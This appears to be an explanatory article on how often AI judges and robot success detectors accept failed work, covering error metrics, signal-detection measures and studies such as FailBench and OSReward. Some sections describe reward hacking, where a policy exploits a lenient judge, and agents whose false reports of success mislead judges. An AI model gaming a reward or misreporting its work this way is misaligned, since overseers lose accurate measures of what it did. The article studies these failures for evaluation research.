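# Leniency and false-success bias in AI judges of chat and robot tasks

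## What does it mean for an AI judge to be lenient?

An AI judge is a model whose verdict on another system's output is used as a score, a data filter, a reward or a signal to stop. Researchers use such judges mainly because checking by hand is slow and expensive, and one robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts to check. A judge is lenient when it passes failed work more readily than it rejects good work.

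*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used about the simplest kind of language-model judge. The judge was given a trivia question, another model's answer and the reference answers, and had to reply with only "correct" or "incorrect". One example question asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The reference answer is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. An answer that gives Edward, Mary and Elizabeth without their numbers counts as wrong because it is under-specified. The two top judges in the study accepted most under-specified answers.

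Other judges, called success detectors, decide whether a robot completed its task. They are vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, phrased the problem as a yes/no question about a clip. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, took a similar approach with a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and put it in a bin. Their detector received five frames and the instruction, and returned "1" for done or "0" for not done. It sometimes returned "1" while the arm was still picking up the can.

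The Tudor answer is a near miss, meaning an output that meets most but not all of the conditions for success. Robots produce many of these. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 robot attempts, mentions a peg that stops just short of its hole, a gripper that looks closed but never makes contact, and a part that the robot releases slightly too early.

A single overly generous verdict on a near miss is weak evidence of leniency, because the same judge may be too harsh on other attempts. In *RoboReward* (2026), a study of vision-language models as scorers of robot videos, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a clip that ends with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of resting on it. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. Determining whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh overall requires counting both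 kinds of mistake.

### What people do with the verdict

The harm from a wrong acceptance depends on how the judge's answer is used. Navasardyan and colleagues list four uses for a judge of robot tasks: scoring evaluations, filtering data, providing a training reward, and signaling when to stop or retry. They observe that the systems around the judge typically treat its answer as the truth. Judges of text have the same four uses.

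*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, used OpenAI's o3-mini for scoring. The judge checked each answer against the reference, allowing for equivalent forms such as decimals and fractions. Accepting a wrong answer raises the tested model's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warn that some reported improvements may reflect such judging errors rather than real gains.

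A policy is the model being trained or tested, whether it writes answers or moves a robot, and a rollout is one complete attempt by it. When an AI judge filters rollouts for training, each false success puts a failed rollout among the good examples, and the policy learns to copy it. *VLAW* (2026), a method for improving a robot policy together with a learned simulator, uses a vision-language model to label which rollouts succeeded, then trains further with those labels. The paper found that the vision-language model's direct yes/no answers were over-optimistic.

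A judge can also supply the reward for training, in which case it is called a reward model. Training tries to increase the judge's score, so a judge that wrongly accepts a failed attempt rewards the policy for failing.

Finally, a verdict can determine whether work continues. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can use a command to set a finishing condition, such as all tests in a folder passing. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". It runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only from what the working model has put into the conversation. A wrong "met" ends the job early and records it as achieved. For robots, Google DeepMind (2026) describes success detection as the choice between retrying a failed attempt and moving on to the next stage of a plan. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini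 Robotics ER 2*, give the example of checking that a light bulb is tight before the robot switches tasks. If the judge accepts a loose bulb, the robot moves on without trying again to tighten it.

### Counting the errors

Any yes/no verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is a success | True positive | False negative |
| Output is a failure | False positive | True negative |

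The usual rates all come from this table:

- The true-positive rate is the share of successes that the judge accepts.
- The false-negative rate is the share of successes that it rejects, so these two add up to 100%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are real successes.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
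- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, whereas precision is the share of passed attempts that actually succeeded.

Accuracy can be misleading when most of the test examples belong to one class. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the clips are failures, so labelling every clip a failure would score almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the model on 60 clips from the same source, half of them successes. It labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes.

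Balanced accuracy exposes this because a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, the same as guessing, however lopsided the test set is. Du and colleagues chose it for that reason, but it doesn't show which way a judge errs. Across the *FailBench* sources that contain both outcomes, RoboFAC-7B averages 0.51, and HY-Embodied-0.5, a model trained for robot work in general, averages 0.54, so the two look about equally poor. But on a further set of 30 clips, all failures, RoboFAC-7B rejected every one and HY-Embodied-0.5 rejected about 7%. If they were used as a source of reward, RoboFAC-7B would reward almost nothing, while HY-Embodied-0.5 would reward most failures like those in the clips.

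### Lenient is different from inaccurate

A judge can also be accurate overall and still be lenient, because accuracy doesn't show which way its errors go. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 180 short science answers that each contained some items from a ten-item checklist and lacked others, so the right verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked which items were present, was wrong on only 4.72% of them. But it accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly all of its errors favored the answer and raised the average score by about half an item.

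Signal-detection theory has a neat way to pull the two properties apart. In the version that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence in real cases and in false ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint. With H for the true-positive rate, F for the false-positive rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

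d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A negative c means the judge leans towards yes, which happens exactly when its false-positive rate is higher than its false-negative rate. A judge that accepts 95% of successes and 25% of failures has a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about −0.5. One that accepts 75% of successes and 5% of failures has the same d′ and the same balanced accuracy (0.85), but its c is about +0.5. The two judges are equally good at telling success from failure and differ only in their threshold. Zhu's judge has a d′ of roughly 4.3 and a c of roughly −0.9, though both estimates are imprecise because it made so few false rejections. By these measures, it is much more discerning than the first judge and also more lenient.

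Thakur and colleagues make a similar separation with a cruder model. They assume that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with a second probability, which they call its leniency bias. Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM-7B have similar probabilities of a right verdict, 0.66 and 0.68, but their leniency biases are 0.99 and 0.19. These figures imply that Llama-2 70B accepts about a third of wrong answers and rejects almost no right ones, while JudgeLM-7B accepts about 6% of wrong answers and rejects about a quarter of right ones.

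However, a model's leniency probably varies by task rather than being a fixed trait. The detector that Gumbsch and colleagues used was lenient on the can task, where it accepted 100% of the successful clips and 26.1% of the others. On a task of putting a nut on a peg, the same model with the same style of prompt was close to useless because it rejected nearly everything, accepting 0.6% of the successful clips and 5.3% of the others.

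### Why weak policies get the most misleading scores

Suppose the 95/25 judge scores a policy that truly succeeds 20% of the time. Out of 400 attempts, 80 are successes, and the judge accepts 76 of them. The other 320 are failures, and it accepts 80 of those. It therefore reports 156 successes, or 39%, which is about double the true rate, and only about half of the accepted attempts are real successes.

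If the same judge scores 400 attempts by a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, it accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 95 of the 380 failures. The reported success rate is 28.5%, nearly six times the true rate, and one in six accepted attempts is a real success.

| True success rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of accepted attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 5% | 28.5% | 17% |
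| 20% | 39% | 49% |
| 50% | 60% | 79% |
| 80% | 81% | 94% |
| 95% | 91.5% | 99% |

The judge is identical in every row. What changes is the supply of failures for it to get wrong. Lee and colleagues give the general formula, which in the terms used here is:

reported rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true rate

For this judge, the reported success rate is 25% plus 0.7 times the true rate. Even a policy that never succeeds therefore scores 25%. The 0.7 factor also makes real progress look smaller. When the true rate quadruples from 5% to 20%, the reported rate rises only from 28.5% to 39%. Above a true rate of about 83%, the reported rate is too low, because there are so few failures left to accept that false negatives outnumber false positives.

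These error rates are not unusually bad. A balanced accuracy of 0.85 is higher than the 0.77 averaged by the best of thirteen detectors on *FailBench*, and the can detector's rates of 100% and 26.1% are close to the invented figures. The unsuccessful clips in the can detector's test were unfinished parts of good demonstrations, so the 26.1% measures how often it accepted a task too early more than how often it accepted a botched attempt. Even small error rates matter when success is rare. Most models scored below 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam* when it came out. If a model's true accuracy were 3%, a judge that accepted every right answer and 2% of wrong ones would report about 5%.

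### Why a policy drifts towards whatever passes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy repeatedly attempts a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more common. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, so when a judge supplies it, a failure the judge accepts counts the same as a real success.

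A judge's errors usually have a pattern. It may accept nearly every clip in which the gripper holds the can, and reject nearly every clip in which the gripper misses. A weak policy can learn to hold the can long before it learns to drop it in the bin, and it would already be rewarded for holding it. If the judge instead accepted a random quarter of failures, the errors might not matter much, because success would still be rewarded almost four times as often as failure, giving the policy a strong incentive to improve.

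Reward hacking is when a policy gains reward through errors in the reward instead of by doing the task. Gumbsch and colleagues describe false positives as drawing the policy towards states that the judge rates as valuable and away from real completion. Reward hacking can also make a false-positive rate measured before training go out of date. That rate is an average over the failures in the test, and as the policy produces more of the failures that pass, the actual rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

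## How often do language-model judges accept wrong answers?

Measured false-positive rates for language-model judges at their usual settings range from about 3% to more than 75%, and some judges accept nearly every failure in test sets of especially hard cases. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the tasks and in the information the judge has for checking answers, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

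*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest rates of accepting wrong answers. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Feedback counted as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

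Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 46.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also accepted less of the valid feedback (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all fourteen judges, even though the prompt instructed them to work step by step, listing the student's mistakes and checking the proposed fix before giving a verdict.

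Accuracy did not reveal the judges' leniency because only 453 of the 5,973 labelled items were invalid. On that mix, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, compared with 92% for a judge that calls every item valid.

Human experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. By the formula in the previous section, the same judge would report about 93% and 95%. Both scores look plausible, but the gap has shrunk from nine points to two, and a developer choosing between the models could easily miss the difference.

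### Correcting the score

Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote, which calls an item valid if at least eight of the fourteen judges do. They used each method to estimate the share of valid feedback for each of six labelled models, and scored the method by its largest error. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points and the majority vote by 14.8. Much of the vote's error came from verdicts that were missing because 9.7% of the judges' outputs didn't match the required format. Repairing most of those outputs reduced the error to 4.8 points. Even so, the majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback.

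The alternative, the minority veto, marks an item as invalid if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points, but the veto still accepted about 69% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close partly because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. On this mix of items, the false acceptances add about five points to the score and the false rejections remove about four, but a different mix would upset that balance. The four-vote threshold also came from the human labels, so the method still depends on annotation.

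The more accurate correction uses regression to estimate the judges' error rates and the models' true scores together. It uses the previous section's formula for the reported rate to predict what share of each model's feedback each judge marks as valid.

With fourteen models giving feedback and fourteen judging it, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (one true share for each model giving feedback and two rates for each judge). Jain and colleagues fitted the unknowns to the observed shares. Without human labels, the fit performs badly, with an error of 15.8 points, because good feedback and lenient judging can produce the same verdicts. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the human-labelled values, and gave the most weight to the share of invalid feedback that each judge rejects. One labelled model was enough to match the minority veto. With five labelled models, the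 error on the remaining one was 1.2 points.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies a similar idea to pass/fail tests of a model. It estimates the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates from a small labelled set, then uses these rates to adjust the test's threshold.

These corrections fix the overall score but don't identify which verdicts were wrong, so they help with evaluation but don't remove failed examples from a training set or stop a judge from rewarding them. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it judges, and later measurements on trivia answers cast doubt on that.

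### The Pc and P+ model

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found a milder bias toward leniency on an easier task. They had language-model judges grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions and compared their grades with human labels. The human graders agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time, so they rarely disagreed about which answers were correct.

In the leniency model from the previous section, Pc is the chance that a judge applies the criterion correctly and P+ is its leniency bias, which is the same for right and wrong answers. A wrong answer passes only when the judge fails to apply the criterion and then says "correct", so:

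false-positive rate = (1 − Pc) × P+

false-negative rate = (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

The false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 1 − Pc, and P+ is the false-positive rate's share of that total. A P+ of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. All eleven judges except JudgeLM-7B had a P+ of 0.69 or more. The last two columns below are calculated from the published estimates.

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
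|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 54% | 8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 28% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |

Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers mainly because Pc rose. Their remaining errors still leaned towards acceptance, but this leaning doesn't always inflate scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine models slightly lower than the human judges did, because there were more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, which gave it more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

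The model is not a reliable description of how judges work. It has two parameters for two error rates, so it can reproduce the rates of any judge that does better than guessing, whether or not that judge ever guesses. It also implies that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, which the study's error analysis contradicts. GPT-4 Turbo accepted under 2% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but 66% of under-specified ones. Its overall rate of 9% therefore depends on the mix of mistakes in the test.

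### Judges of computer tasks

Checking a trivia answer against a reference is much easier than checking whether an agent has done a job on a computer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer tasks. Agents attempted tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows in 1,019 runs, and 43% of the runs succeeded. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions, but had no tools for inspecting the computer.

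The median judge accepted about 21% of failed runs and rejected about 4.5% of successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, accepting 11.1% of failures and rejecting 8.9% of successes. GPT-5.5 was nearly as accurate, accepting 12.2% of failures and rejecting 8.2% of successes. Qwen3-VL-30B was among the most lenient, accepting 53.7% of failures and rejecting almost no successes.

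Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong verdicts by type. In about two thirds of them, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Part of that imbalance arises because the test contains more failures than successes. Opus 4.8's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are fairly close.

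The paper's results table doesn't fit its claim that every judge's leading error is accepting incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 accepted 7.8% of failures and rejected 27% of successes, or about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections. Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaned towards rejection, accepting 12.8% of failures and rejecting 19.1% of successes, although it was clearly lenient on Zhu's science checklists. GPT-5.4 made both errors at nearly the same rate, accepting 13.0% of failures and rejecting 12.7% of successes.

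The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the judge has screenshots.

A harder subset of 284 runs concentrates on such cases and comes mostly from runs on which the human annotators disagreed. Opus 4.8 accepted 30.3% of the failures in this subset, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5%. These rates would overstate the errors on an ordinary mix of runs.

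Training can make a judge much less lenient. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then used reinforcement learning on false successes. Its false-positive rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, while its false-negative rate rose from 1.1% to 13.4%. Balanced accuracy improved from 0.79 to 0.86, so the judge also became better at telling successes from failures.

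### Expert questions, trivia and law in 2026

Recent models make few mistakes when they have a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models on 600 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, for a total of 60 judge designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and 68% of the errors were wrong answers that the judges accepted.

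That 68% is a share of errors, so it isn't comparable to the false-positive rates above. Wrong acceptances made up about 2.4% of all verdicts, so if half of the answers were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 5%.

Accepting wrong answers accounted for 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 43% of gpt-oss-120b's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them.

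More detailed prompts also made the judges stricter. Wrong acceptances fell from 81% of errors with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. The number of wrong acceptances fell less sharply, from about 330 to 249, but wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226, so the longest prompt produced more errors overall.

The true rate of wrong acceptances could be somewhat higher than these figures. When at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an item, their verdict was used as the correct label, and people labeled only the other 47 items. A wrong answer that nearly every design accepted would therefore have counted as right. Such shared mistakes were common in the feedback study, though they are probably rarer when judges have a reference.

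Without references, small judges accept far more wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (November 2026) tested four open models of 9 to 13 billion parameters as judges of answers to 750 trivia questions, mostly about well-known subjects. The judges saw only the question and the answer. An answer counted as right if it matched the answer key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could see the reference, accepted it. People agreed with 93% of Sonnet's verdicts in a sample.

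At the default threshold, where a judge accepts any answer it rates as more likely right than wrong, the four judges accepted 18–55% of wrong answers and rejected 4–25% of right ones. Raising the threshold until each judge accepted only about 35% of all answers cut the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) to 1–3%, but the judges then rejected 43–59% of right answers. The same model can therefore look lenient or severe depending on the threshold, so a false-positive rate describes a judge only at the threshold used.

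The rate also depended on which model had written the answers. The Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 33% of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B but 49% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama got more questions right, so the ones it missed may have been questions the judge didn't know enough to grade correctly. A gap this large is a problem for corrections that assume each judge has one fixed false-positive rate.

Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and two of the paper's authors checked its verdicts. The judge accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones. It sometimes rejected answers that the human raters accepted as consistent with the official one, though less specific. The trivia judges made the opposite error, wrongly accepting under-specified answers. Some apparent leniency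 or strictness is disagreement about how complete an answer has to be.

### References, difficulty and format

A judge with a reference answer can compare two answers instead of having to know the right one. At default thresholds, the lowest rates above come from judges with references, and the small judges without references accepted many more wrong answers. Those small judges got down to 1–3% only with much stricter thresholds, which made them reject about half of the right answers. The comparison between judges with and without references is suggestive at best, because the models and questions also differ.

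Even when given the correct answer, judges are less reliable on some tasks than others. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges on eight sets of questions, always supplying the correct answer. The top judges were right on 92–97% of verdicts in mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to leniency.

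The results on computer tasks show the effect of difficulty more directly. Opus 4.8's false-positive rate nearly tripled between the full set and the hard subset, but its false-negative rate more than tripled, from 8.9% to 30.2%. Almost all of Qwen3-VL-30B's extra errors were wrong acceptances. Harder cases make judges less accurate in general, and a judge that already leans towards acceptance has many more failures it can wrongly accept.

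When judges award marks, a lenient judge gives higher marks on average than human graders do. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared 17 open models with human graders on the exams of 1,038 students. Two of the most generous models gave about 10 points too many on a scale of roughly 65. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the most and least severe of 12 essay judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation with human marks didn't reveal this gap, because a judge can rank essays correctly while marking all of them too high or too low.

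Pairwise judging needs no pass mark because the judge is asked which of two answers is better. If the judge has to choose one, then whenever it is wrong it accepts the worse answer and rejects the better one, so there is no separate false-positive rate. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right on average.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct labels, agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges comparing pairs can also favour an answer because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small Qwen judge and 12–15% from stronger MiniMax models.

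None of these studies gave the same judges the same answers in both formats, so they can't show which format leads to fewer mistakes. Pairwise judging is limited as a test of whether work is acceptable, because a forced choice produces a winner even when both answers are wrong.

### The range the evidence supports

The table lists the studies that measured both error rates. Each range runs from the lowest rate for any judge to the highest, and the figures in a row may come from different judges.

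| Study | What was judged | Judges | Source of truth | Wrong accepted | Right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, 2024 | Answers to 400 trivia questions, with references | 11 | Human labels | 6–54% | 0–26% |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Feedback on 366 programs | 14 | Human experts | Over 75% for most | Under 4% for most |
| *Beyond Case Law*, April 2026 | Legal answers, with official answers | 1 | Two human raters | 3% | 15% |
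| Sun and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,019 computer-task runs | 27 | Human labels | 8–54% | 0–27% |
| Sun and colleagues, hard subset | 284 of those runs | 27 | Human labels | 23–98.5% | 0–70% |
| Yue and Vance, November 2026 | Answers to 750 trivia questions, no references, default threshold | 4 | Answer key and model audit | 18–55% | 4–25% |

A strong judge with a clear reference answer can reasonably be expected to have a false-positive rate of about 3–12%. The best judges of computer tasks had rates of 11–14% on the full set and around 30% or more on the hard set. Smaller judges without references often accept between a fifth and a half of wrong answers at their default thresholds. The rates above 75% come from one demanding task and from models released by 2025, so they are poor evidence about current models, but they do show that a judge can accept more than three-quarters of wrong answers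 and still be around 90% accurate.

Anyone relying on a judge for a new task would do better to measure its false-positive rate on that task than to use one from the table. This requires outputs labelled as failures. With 200 of them, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the model being judged succeeds 95% of the time, finding 200 failures takes a random sample of about 4,000 outputs.

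## How often do robot success detectors accept failed attempts?

Research on robot success detectors is newer and has more gaps than research on language-model judges, and most of it dates from 2026. It begins in 2023, when Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a general vision-language model, to answer yes/no questions about clips. In one test, where a robot arm inserted gears into a basket, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.94–0.96 with the same camera as in training. With a camera behind the basket, it was still about 0.90, while detectors built specially for each gear fell to 0.51–0.78. On first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, the fine-tuned model reached only 0.62.

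Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned the open-source model MiniGPT-4. A few attempts from the test setting were enough to train an accurate detector, but training in one environment transferred poorly to another. Luo and Du and colleagues both mainly examined whether a detector would keep working when the scene or the instruction changed. Du and colleagues left the effects of false positives and false negatives to later work.

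### The FailBench results

The widest test so far is *FailBench*, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026. It contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. The tasks range from kitchen chores and bin picking to cable clipping and assembly. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the rest come from people making mistakes on purpose or from altered recordings of successful attempts. The labels come from the original sources, but Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced any clip whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

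They tested 13 detectors: six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for robot work in general, and five specialists trained to detect robot failures.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.77, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 0.75. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 0.69. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone, a small gain for running three models.

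The averages hide large differences between sources. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of tabletop tasks. On contact-rich assembly, where a person steers a robot arm through jobs on a standard test board, no detector scored above 0.60 and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. (In a second run with different settings, Gemma got 0.61 on the same clips, so 0.60 isn't a hard ceiling.)

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of visual evidence needed to judge the outcome. A viewer can usually tell from ordinary video which object moved, but a fully seated peg and one that sticks out slightly may differ by a few dozen pixels. In the clips they inspected, detectors mostly caught robots handling the wrong object but missed most cases where the gripper had closed on nothing or the grasp had slipped. They didn't label the whole benchmark by type of failure, so they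 present this explanation as an interpretation of examples, not a measurement.

However, *Robometer* (2026), which introduced another reward model for robot videos, reports that in cluttered scenes the *RoboReward* detector often gave full marks when the robot moved something other than the target bowl.

### Does FailBench show leniency?

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 46 percentage points, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 46%.

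One of the 14 sources measures this more directly because all 30 of its scripted kitchen attempts fail. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 12 of them as failures and accepted the other 18. Gemma recognized 22. In a second run, with settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible, Gemini recognized 17 and Gemma 19, so the gap shrank from ten clips to two. Even ignoring the difference between runs, 12 out of 30 is compatible with a true recognition rate between about 25% and 58%. Both models accept some obvious failures, but 30 clips are too few to rank the models or give a usable rate.

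The paper's abstract goes further and reports a systematic bias towards predicting success when the evidence is ambiguous. This claim is based on reading a small share of the errors, along with Gemma's written reasoning, without a fixed protocol. Navasardyan and colleagues say that none of the findings from this reading are statistically supported.

In one clip, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty to the end. Gemma's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl and rated the attempt a success. In another clip, a toy ends up at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's output raised but did not settle whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, and still rated the attempt a success.

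Gemma also wrote longer reasoning when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). The abstract presents this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't fix the bias. But harder clips probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison doesn't show how reasoning longer about the same clip would affect Gemma's accuracy.

The paper's tables allow a better estimate of how many of a detector's errors are accepted failures and how many are rejected successes. For every pair of detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues report the overlap in errors, which is the number of clips both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialists, answers "failure" to almost everything, so it gets nearly all of the 1,021 successes wrong and almost none of the failures. A detector whose errors overlap heavily with RoboFAC-7B's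 must therefore be rejecting many successes.

If RoboFAC-7B rejected every clip, the overlap with another detector would be:

overlap = (1,021 × false-negative rate) ÷ (1,021 + 1,176 × false-positive rate)

The pooled balanced accuracy, which counts every clip equally, gives the sum of the same two rates:

false-positive rate + false-negative rate = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy)

The overlap and the pooled balanced accuracy together determine the false-positive and false-negative rates. For Gemini 3 Flash, they are 0.11 and 0.74, which gives a false-positive rate of about 36% and a false-negative rate of about 16%. The table shows the same calculation for other detectors, next to the false-positive rate on the 30 kitchen failures in the main run.

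| Detector | Pooled balanced accuracy | Failures accepted (estimate) | Successes rejected (estimate) | Kitchen failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 15% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 36% | 16% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 40% | 22% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 32% | 34% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.65 | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| Guardian | 0.61 | 67% | 11% | 70% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.59 | 17% | 65% | 100% |
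| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 0.53 | 81% | 13% | 93% |

The estimates could be off by a few percentage points because the published figures are rounded and RoboFAC-7B accepts a few clips. But they are consistent with the error overlaps with HY-Embodied-0.5, which accepts most failures. Gemini shares many of that model's errors (an overlap of 0.33), while Gemma shares few (0.14).

FailBench contains good evidence of leniency in some detectors. Gemini 3 Flash, both Qwen models and Guardian accept a much larger share of failures than the share of successes they reject. GPT-4o is roughly neutral. Gemma leans toward rejecting successes, which is a problem for the claim of a systematic bias, because Gemma's reasoning suggested that bias. The apple and toy examples show how Gemma can accept a failure, but by these estimates about two thirds of its errors are rejected successes.

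The last column also shows that a small set of failures from one source can be misleading. RoboReward-8B accepted all 30 kitchen failures, but across the whole benchmark it appears to accept only about a sixth of failures and to reject most successes.

### Cropping to the part that matters

Detectors may miss contact because it takes up so little of the picture, so Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether a closer view helps. A first model takes four frames and the instruction, and draws a box around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The detector then judges the attempt as before, but with fixed-camera views cropped to that box. Wrist cameras and other moving cameras keep their full view.

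With Gemini 3 Flash doing both steps, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the number of verdicts that changed. One simulated source gained 11 points, while two real ones each lost more than four. Contact-rich assembly improved only from 0.57 to 0.59.

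When Gemma was the detector, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping (0.784 against 0.787), and enlarging the crop worked slightly less well (0.774). The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than adding detail, so cropping wouldn't help a model that can't tell a seated peg from an unseated one.

The effect of cropping on leniency is unclear. Of the 30 kitchen failures, Gemini recognized 17 without cropping and 15 with it. With the same crop boxes, Gemma recognized 24, up from 19 without cropping.

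### Why training on failures made detectors worse

All five specialist models scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Two of them, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, output "failure" for almost any clip, and their errors overlap by 0.82.

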